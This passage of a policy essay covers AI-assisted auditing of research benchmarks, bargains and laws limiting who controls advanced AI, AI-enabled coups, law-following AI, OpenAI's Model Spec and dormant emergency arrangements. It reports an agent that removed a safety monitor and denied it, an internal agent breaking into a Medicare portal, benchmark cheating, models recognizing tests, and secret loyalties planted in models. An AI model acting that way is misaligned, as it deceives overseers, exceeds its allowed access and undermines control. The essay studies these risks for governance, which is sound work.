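TasteVal has gaps that more funding could fill now. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, because real research rarely comes with a clear score. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. No experts attempted these harder versions, so nobody knows whether their efficiency would have fallen as much. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, so if each of the 24 experts made one attempt, the baseline cost about $220,000, which is very little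 compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

The baseline is still narrow because the tasks are small and easy to score, and they leave out the choice of which problem to work on. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, used a leading political scientist's published work as their baseline and found that the newest models design better studies but mostly fail to choose better questions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence from another test that it cannot. Even within TasteVal, the models' final scores have doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no acceleration. Since these measures support different conclusions, examiners should collect human results on several of them.

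### Auditing with AI help

Examiners can add many checks later, when better AI is available to help them, and some checks will have to wait until then. Anthropic, for example, already plans to have AI search its development logs, which no person could read in full. Models could also write new test questions, look for errors in a safety argument, or translate parts of it into Lean.

TasteVal includes a small working example. After each run, an auditor built on Opus 5.5 read the full transcripts and logs and flagged submissions that had used forbidden methods to get their scores. People then confirmed each flag. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from the current frontier models.

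People reviewed only what the auditor had flagged, so this procedure is better at catching false accusations than missed cheating. Opus 5.5 also audited its own runs. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites research finding that AI judges give higher scores to systems whose mistakes resemble their own, so adding an auditor from another developer would help.

People should also review a random sample of the runs that the auditor passed. Even if reviewers read all 42 runs that Opus 5.5 completed and found no cheating, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To bring that limit below 1 percent, they would need about 300 clean runs, and they would have to recognize cheating when they saw it. Planting known violations among the runs would test both the auditor and the reviewers.

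AI graders also need access to the work itself. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compared several graders. One had no access to the finished files, and its errors were concentrated on criteria that depended on how the work turned out. Another could be wrong about 30 percent of the time when judging whether data in different parts of the work agreed, two to three times the best grader's error rate. An AI auditor that saw only a company's summary of its logs would probably have similar trouble.

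The graders' standards have to come from people, at least at first. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) found that AI judges calibrated on experts' assessments of political content agreed with the expert consensus about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Frontier models without that calibration could not reach that level of agreement, however carefully the researchers worded the instructions. *Into the Unknown* (2026) checks its automated grader by asking scientists to criticize AI-written follow-ups to their own papers. It then measures how many of the criticisms the grader's rubric covers, and how often the grader agrees with the scientist on the covered ones.

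Safety institutes could collect judgments of this kind now, on real safety arguments and test results, and store them where developers can't train on them. They should record the experts' reasons and disagreements as well as their scores, since a later examiner may need to know why two good researchers disagreed. They could also keep older models whose behavior people have studied closely. Marro and colleagues found that their rankings of models stayed consistent when weaker models replaced people as judges of narrow claims, so an old, well-understood model might still help check a new one. Their evidence comes from mathematics, though, where a claim of error is usually either right or wrong.

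## Limits on the power of those who control advanced AI

A model that follows its instructions perfectly is still dangerous if the person instructing it wants to take over a country. Limits on who may direct advanced AI, and for what purposes, are easier to agree on while nobody knows who will control the strongest systems. Later, the people who control those systems would have the most to lose from limits and would be best able to block them.

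### A bargain before anyone has won

MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought suggest that the United States and China, for example, could agree now that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that each has a reason to sign before the race is decided, because a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources is worth more than a 20 percent chance of all of it, but that the winner would have no reason to share afterward.

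Both options give a country 20 percent of the world's power on average, so the argument depends on risk aversion. Suppose each country values a share *s* of that power at √*s*, so the first tenth matters much more than the last. A 20 percent chance of all the power is then worth 0.2, and a guaranteed 20 percent share is worth √0.2, or about 0.45. The country would accept a guaranteed share as small as 4 percent in place of the gamble, because √0.04 is 0.2.

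More generally, a country with a probability *p* of winning would accept any guaranteed share above *p*², and its rival would accept any share above (1 − *p*)². They can bargain over the remaining 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the rival would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
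| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A deal therefore stays possible long after one country pulls ahead, but the weaker country can expect worse and worse terms. Overconfidence is a bigger obstacle to a deal than one country's lead. If both countries think they have a 70 percent chance of winning, each wants at least a 49 percent share, so a deal is just possible. If they both put their chances at 75 percent, no deal is possible because each wants at least 56 percent and the two shares add up to more than 100 percent.

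The bargain also fails if leaders care mainly about dominance. A leader who values a share *s* at *s*² would give up a 20 percent chance of everything only for a guaranteed 45 percent. A like-minded rival with the other 80 percent chance would want 89 percent, so no split would satisfy both. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people usually pay proportionally more to avoid catastrophic losses as they get richer, so the wealth that AI creates could make governments more cautious. That is a better argument for sharing wealth than for sharing power, because two rich countries still can't both be dominant.

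The example also assumes that the loser gets nothing. If nuclear weapons would let the loser keep a tenth of the world's power, the weaker country's minimum would rise from 4 percent to almost 20 percent, and the guarantee in the original argument would be barely worth having.

### Holding the winner to its promise

A winner could break the agreement, but the agreement can be worthwhile without complete trust. Suppose the country with a 20 percent chance of winning would keep its own word and thinks a victorious rival would do so with probability *q*. The agreement is then worth (0.2 + 0.8*q*) × √0.2 to that country, which exceeds 0.2 whenever *q* is above about 31 percent. But *q* could be close to zero if nobody could resist the winner.

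MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could help two countries keep a treaty. The countries could verifiably restrict their automated militaries to obeying it, or build neutral "treaty bots" to enforce it. But these tools might arrive only after the race is over, and they require proof of what a rival's military AI will do, which nobody can yet provide. They could also hold both countries to an agreement indefinitely, even if both came to regret it.

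Delivering part of the bargain in advance is probably safer. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend distributing data centers and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. A country that already has working data centers and current models keeps some leverage if the winner breaks its word. This gives China nothing, and each additional site that holds model weights is another place to steal them from. But allies could start this year without a treaty between rivals.

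### How a small group could seize a country

The bargain looks more achievable within a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no person or tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. People such as judges, soldiers and civil servants could also enforce such a rule, as long as AI has not replaced them.

Even dictators need supporters, who can desert them. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a clerk can leak an order. A leader with an automated army and bureaucracy would depend on far fewer people.

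Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which AI could make a seizure of power easier:

- A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into models that armies and ministries later adopt.
- A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking or weapons design while everyone else has weaker ones.

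These arguments are hypothetical, since nobody has yet carried out a coup this way, and whoever tried would still need access to weapons, money or state systems. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of AI taking over by itself, because taking over is easier for a model when powerful people help it. Automated research would also leave fewer employees able to notice a model's secret loyalty. A ban on AI systems loyal to individuals needs to be in force before an army buys such systems, because the commander who benefits could then use them to block the ban.

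### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes roles, such as those in government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. It calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". A government staffed largely by henchmen would be more prone to tyranny, because these agents might be much more willing than human employees to carry out unlawful orders.

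Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code, which works badly for laws that need interpretation. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that models can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability, and that future agents could look up changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases.

The usual alternative is to make people pay for the harm their agents do. This works least well in government, where legal immunity often protects both officials and the state. Lawsuits would also do little against someone who had already taken control of the courts.

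Existing law imposes duties on persons, so it does not supply duties for these agents to follow. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling AI to follow the law with telling cows to do so. A legislature would have to give AI agents their own duties. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, says the framework's central innovation is to let agents bear duties without the full rights of legal persons, and looks for analogues in existing law, including Spain's.

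This work is at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) is not intended as a record of consensus. A legislature that wanted such duties in force before agencies automate most of their work would have to start before many details are settled. It could begin with a short list of clear-cut crimes, such as murder, blackmail and election fraud.

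Law-following AI protects people only as well as the law does. A ruler who controls the legislature can make his orders legal. In a country whose laws already serve the ruler, AI agents that never break those laws would make repression more thorough. Constitutional rules help because they are harder to change, but agents would still need a rule for whose interpretation to follow when a president and a court disagree.

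### What OpenAI's Model Spec covers

A model specification is a developer's description of how its models should behave. OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build on its models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

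Several rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* bear on seizures of power. The 2025 version ruled out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares that version with the updated one and finds these red lines unchanged. In the update, the top-level rules, which no customer can override, put more emphasis on obeying applicable laws. A new section requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report signs that someone has compromised the oversight.

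If models followed these rules, they would refuse to do much of the work a coup requires. But only OpenAI can write the top-level rules, and it can change them. The October update moved the rule on controlling side effects from the top level to one that users can override. This may make little practical difference, but OpenAI needed nobody else's consent to do it. The 2025 version also described the intended behavior of the models behind OpenAI's products, so it is unclear how far it covered a model that only employees used. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards.

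OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. A week earlier, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Other developers also publish specifications, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on writing them and lists eight open problems. The EU's code of practice asks signatories for a document specifying how they intend a model to operate, according to the encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*. A regulator could use that document to check a company's claims, but publishing it does more to guard against a coup, because a judge or an army officer can then see whose orders a model is supposed to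 refuse, and anyone can compare versions, as Mowshowitz did.

### Laws, specifications and proof

| Safeguard | What it mainly needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Government agents must refuse illegal orders | A law | Otherwise an official can buy from a more obliging supplier |
| No single person may retrain or redirect military AI | A law | The commander it restrains would not adopt it voluntarily |
| The model refuses to help anyone seize power, including its developer | A published specification | Outsiders can see any exemptions and notice changes |
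| The model accepts shutdown and reports tampering | A published specification | Operators and inspectors need to know what to expect |
| The model has no secret loyalty | Proof | A developer could publish the same specification either way |
| The model obeys its limits when a senior official tells it not to | Proof | OpenAI's own models do not yet fully follow its Spec |

A model can refuse an illegal order and still let its operators switch it off. The official who gave the order could then have the model retrained to obey, so a specification requiring refusal isn't enough without a law on retraining. Such a law could require two separate bodies to approve the retraining and a record of it that inspectors can read.

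*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that AI agents obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before giving them government power. Of the limits on those who control advanced AI, this proof takes the longest to arrange. Examiners can give a model illegal orders in a simulated ministry, but models increasingly recognize tests, and a secret loyalty might appear only in response to one person's name or a particular phrase. Examiners therefore need records, kept from the start, of the training data and of everyone who changed it.

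### Dependence and political weight

More than a billion people now use AI. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on November 19, its first day of trading. Both could make limits harder to pass later, because more businesses and shareholders now stand to lose from them.

AI companies have a strong financial incentive to lobby. Suppose a proposed law would reduce Anthropic's value by a tenth, or $175 billion. If spending $100 million on lobbying made the law just one percentage point less likely to pass, it would save shareholders $1.75 billion on average. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Leading the Future, a political group backed by technology investors and OpenAI's president, was starting with more than $100 million. Companies also help write the rules, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 with competing proposals for federal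 law.

So far, however, the side with more money has not reliably won. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had supported the ban. California, New York and Illinois then passed their AI laws as the industry grew. After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, Reuters reported that investors worried the result would slow data center construction. Voters had many reasons besides AI, but investors evidently didn't think AI companies were too powerful to restrict. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts American anxiety about AI with Asia's embrace of it, so a backlash in one country may not spread to others.

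The state laws are weak evidence about stronger limits, because companies had little reason to fight fines of $1 million. A backlash over jobs or electricity could also fade without anyone restricting who may direct military AI, which is a less familiar subject.

Dependence on AI obstructs some limits more than others. Shutting down a widely used model would disrupt millions of people, and it becomes harder each year. Requiring the same model to refuse illegal orders would barely affect ordinary users, so their dependence gives little reason to expect that rule to fail. Its likely opponents are the few people who want an exemption, and they will have more influence once they control the strongest systems. People who depend on AI also need not depend on one company, as long as they can switch to a rival or an open model.

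### Early controls and government power

Strong early controls could create the concentration of power they are meant to prevent. An agency that decides which models may run could approve only obedient ones. A government that reserved the most capable models for itself would give a few officials exclusive access, one of the dangers that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Emergency powers to stop a model need limits for the same reason.

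Leaving control with the companies also has dangers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes control of AI that is "concentrated in the hands of a few", and Parekh reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, opposes a single superintelligence. But OpenAI can sell its models to everyone and still keep a stronger one for its staff. If a model refuses government orders because of its developer's values, the developer in effect has a veto over an elected government. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the law a more legitimate standard, under which legislators and courts set the limits for both companies and officials.

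The danger from government is smaller if the state can stop a model but can't secretly direct it. Legislators and courts should also have access to models as capable as the executive's, or they will struggle to scrutinize how the executive uses its own. Having several suppliers would make it harder for one official to demand obedience from all of them. Open models are a further check on power, though releasing weights carries risks.

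The order in which a legislature acts matters too. It could require government agents to refuse illegal orders before giving any agency new powers over private developers. It could also make those powers expire unless legislators renew them, while keeping the limits on the government's own AI permanent.

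## What can be added later and how to prepare it

Legislators who try to pass everything at once may pass nothing, so they need to know what they can safely leave for later. An arrangement can wait if a late version would still prevent or repair most of the harm, and if nobody is likely to gain the power to block it in the meantime. Keeping the option open still takes some work now, because it can be lost without anyone deciding to give it up.

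### Arrangements that can wait

Detailed technical standards, such as how often an examiner should repeat a test or what a log must contain, can be added later. An agency can write them fairly quickly, more advanced AI could help, and the first versions will probably be wrong. Legislators can prepare by passing the basic duty now and letting an agency write and amend the details. If the statute fixes a detail, officials have less room to correct it later. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let them raise its compute threshold but not lower it.

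Rules for AI in particular sectors, such as banking or medicine, can often wait too. These sectors already have regulators, and most failures there are visible and limited enough for a later rule to prevent a repeat. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main regime and into the existing machinery rules, which must contain matching requirements by August 2028. However, a late rule may exempt systems already on sale, as the US chemicals law did with existing chemicals. Hospitals and banks can prepare by signing contracts that let them switch off or replace an AI system.

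Liability law decides who pays when AI causes harm. Courts can start with existing law on carelessness and defective products, and legislators can refine it once they have seen real cases. Granting companies immunity early would prevent this, because they would fight to keep it. Deleting logs would also prevent it, because victims without records may be unable to prove that AI caused the harm. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, lists uncertainty about causation among the main limits of liability. Waiting can also hold back useful products by leaving the law unclear. The paper attributes a rapid rise in registered drones in the United States to clear federal rules introduced in 2016.

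A government can raise unemployment benefits or pay for retraining after jobs disappear. If it designs a large program now, it has to guess which workers will need it. But before jobs disappear, it needs a way to identify people who have lost work and pay them quickly, because money that arrives after someone has lost a home undoes much less of the harm.

Sharing the financial benefits of AI is riskier to postpone. A legislature can tax AI profits once it knows how large they are, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using such taxes to fund journalism and the arts. But the people who would pay the taxes grow richer and more influential while legislators wait, and a twenty-year tax exemption granted to attract a data center could keep later governments from taxing it. Countries have to agree to share benefits before one of them wins the AI race.

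### The case for waiting longer

Rules for new technologies often use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what legislators care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where the proxy fails and the rule no longer serves its purpose.

American export controls on supercomputers show how a compute threshold can become outdated. In 1991 the controls covered computers capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had raised the limit to 85,000 million by the end of 2000, about 436 times the 1991 limit. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the limit no longer kept computing power from anyone. The government kept using the same measure of performance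 until 2006.

A proxy can also cover too little or too much from the start. In 1992 Congress wrote a detailed law on home music copying because it expected digital tape recorders to become common. The law's definition of a digital recording left out computer hard drives, so a court later held that the law did not apply to an early MP3 player. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, by contrast, technically covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it.

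Treaties are slower to repair. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in Earth orbit, but the Soviet Union developed a missile system that would come down before completing an orbit. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Soviets did not agree to a ban covering these missiles until 1979.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, before they try to restrict who can have powerful AI. Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and finding security flaws in the computers of schools and hospitals. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. Restrictions can fail all at once if someone leaks a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate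 that restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, because open models are so close behind closed ones.

They also think that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a government that restricts people's freedom because of such an estimate is acting on a belief that reasonable people can reject. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) objects more broadly to the common view that rapid technological change requires equally rapid lawmaking.

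Early rules can also lock in the wrong categories. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of treating all AI in insurance or hiring as high-risk, even though one system might reject applicants while another only reads scanned forms.

### How the EU revised its timetable

Legislators fixed the starting dates for the EU AI Act's requirements on "high-risk" systems in 2024, before the technical standards existed. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed the European Commission's April 2025 deadline for finishing them, then a second deadline in August 2025. They published the first harmonized standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

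Several governments were also late to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Commission warned that these delays could significantly raise the cost of compliance, and in November 2025 it proposed changing the timetable. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will now start on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The duties on developers of general-purpose models kept their original dates.

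This correction was fairly quick but came very late. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change became law on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. Companies that had prepared on time gained little from spending money early, while those that had counted on a delay benefited.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only postponed the AI Act's excessive demands without removing them. That is mostly right about the high-risk rules, and their new dates could slip too if the remaining standards are late. But the regulation that postponed those rules also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, effective December 2, 2026. Legislators could add this ban easily because the Act already had a list of prohibited practices and required regular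 reviews of it.

Some of the harm from the delay is permanent. A company that first sells a high-risk system before the rules start can generally keep selling it without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring system that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. The delay added 16 months' worth of products to this exempt group. Legislators could have limited the damage by giving existing products a later deadline instead of an open-ended exemption.

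### Why this is not a case for doing nothing

Most of these mistakes were in details, which an agency with staff and legal power can correct. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its chips to fit the rule and sold the new versions there. A year later the department restricted those too, and the new rule took effect less than a week after its announcement. A year is a long time to leave a loophole open, but it would probably have stayed open much longer without an existing agency and statute.

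The Institute for Law & AI recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule often, and letting agencies update it quickly, but concedes that agencies often treat required reviews as a formality. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that oversight bodies must be able to detect when their measures are failing, because replacing each failed test with a better one is not enough. That takes experienced people, who have to be in place before the measure fails.

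Anyone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience should still want to start work on it now. The policies they expect to help whatever happens with AI include whistleblower protection, incident reporting, early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government, and several of these take years to build. They call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming" and explain that it requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly.

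The main disagreement is over heavier restrictions, such as licenses for frontier models or limits on open weights, and it depends largely on how fast AI will improve. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that recursive self-improvement will begin within 2 to 10 years and make most assumptions about AI's limits irrelevant. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, describes biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk. If either is right, waiting for proof of harm could leave no time to respond.

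Governments can act without settling this dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves advise policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than the two expect. One way to prepare is to draft a dormant arrangement in advance and adopt or activate it only when a stated event occurs.

### Designing a dormant arrangement

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), argues that binding international rules for frontier AI are currently almost impossible. The United States prefers to protect its industry, and China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights. A crisis could briefly weaken this resistance, but governments would then have little time to write rules.

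Some dormant arrangements are already law and take effect once a set condition is met. Since the 2008 financial crisis, for example, a bank whose score for systemic importance passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. Other arrangements are only drafts that a legislature or a group of governments still has to adopt. A draft is easier to prepare because nobody has to give up power yet, but whether it is adopted depends on political will at the time.

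Suppose several countries want to be ready for an AI agent that breaks into computers across borders. Following Chatham House on most points, they could prepare in six steps:

1. Agree on the core. The draft should settle which incidents it covers, what a company must hand over, and who can order the company to stop its agent. Governments can agree on this text without signing it.
2. Make it modular. Separate parts for hospitals, power grids and banks would let governments activate only the ones they need.
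3. Name the trigger. It could be unauthorized entry by an AI system into computers in at least two countries, with disruption to an essential service.
4. Assign an existing body. National AI safety institutes could confirm the trigger and coordinate the response, if governments give them that duty and pay for it. For a financial shock, the Financial Stability Board already has crisis procedures that it could extend to AI.
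5. Rehearse. An exercise would show whether the contact numbers work and whether a company's lawyers would release its logs at night.
6. Set a review date and an expiry date. The countries could review the draft every year and let it lapse after three unless they renew it.

The trigger is also a proxy, so it can fail. For example, an agent that quietly altered medical records in two countries might cause no disruption for weeks. To cover such cases, the draft could let any two institutes activate it on their own judgment for 72 hours, after which governments would have to approve an extension. The time limit would also reduce the harm from a false alarm.

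An expiry date is safer for a dormant draft than for a rule in force. If the draft lapses, the countries lose their preparation but no current protection, and they can still use the old text as a starting point.

### One incident, with and without a draft

Imagine a company discovers that its agent has broken into 100 hospital computers in three countries and is still spreading. The times below are assumptions, except the nine days, which come from the Medicare breach.

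| Step | With a rehearsed arrangement already in law | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| The warning reaches the responsible officials | 2 hours | 9 days |
| The countries agree that it is an emergency | 6 hours | 3 days |
| Officials find the legal power to stop the agent and use it | 4 hours | 14 days |
| Technical staff get the logs and send hospitals a fix | 12 hours | 5 days |
| Total | 1 day | 31 days |

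If the number of affected computers started at 100 and doubled every three days, it would reach about 126 after one day and about 129,000 after 31. If governments had a draft ready but still had to adopt it, the number would fall somewhere in between, because they would save the time needed for drafting but not for voting.

The real gap would probably be smaller, because people improvise. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. An independent researcher stopped its spread that evening by buying a domain name. But Chatham House reports that some British hospital organizations improvised by shutting down their own systems as a precaution, because central advice had not come early enough. An assigned office could have sent that advice within hours, even before anyone had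 a fix.

Preparation also affects the permanent rules that follow a crisis. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted conventions on warning and helping each other in nuclear accidents. They negotiated at the IAEA, which had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020, but its members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025. Chatham House finds important parts of that agreement missing or non-binding. Preparation was not the only difference, since the origin of COVID-19 was disputed and governments blamed each other.

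### How preparation can fail

Governments may never agree on the trigger, and the United States and China have not yet agreed on one for their new incident channel. A trigger that depends on who is to blame is especially likely to fail, since a company could claim for weeks that a human hacker had misused its agent. Governments would do better to define the trigger by what happened to the victims and investigate the cause afterward.

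The assigned body may have no staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk open at all hours takes at least five people working 40 hours each, allowing for holidays. Three countries with one desk each would need 15 people just to answer the phone, plus the engineers who would examine the agent. Legislators can easily cut the budget for these staff in a quiet year, since the staff will seem to have little to do. Having the staff investigate ordinary incident reports between emergencies would make the cost easier to justify and keep their skills current.

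A draft can also become outdated. If it covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, officials might face an agent that runs on a smaller distilled model, which the draft wouldn't cover. An annual review would probably catch this if the reviewers were not the original drafters and had the authority to change the text.

Finally, the first crisis may be too fast or too severe. Even the one-day response in the table would have come too late to stop most WannaCry infections. For incidents that fast, Chatham House recommends building automatic "circuit breakers" and shutdown controls into AI systems, which developers have to do before release. If the crisis is an engineered pandemic, even a prompt agreement could only limit further deaths. Activating a dormant arrangement also wouldn't give governments information that nobody had recorded. To enforce a draft limit on training compute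 after a disaster, for example, they would still need to know where the chips were.
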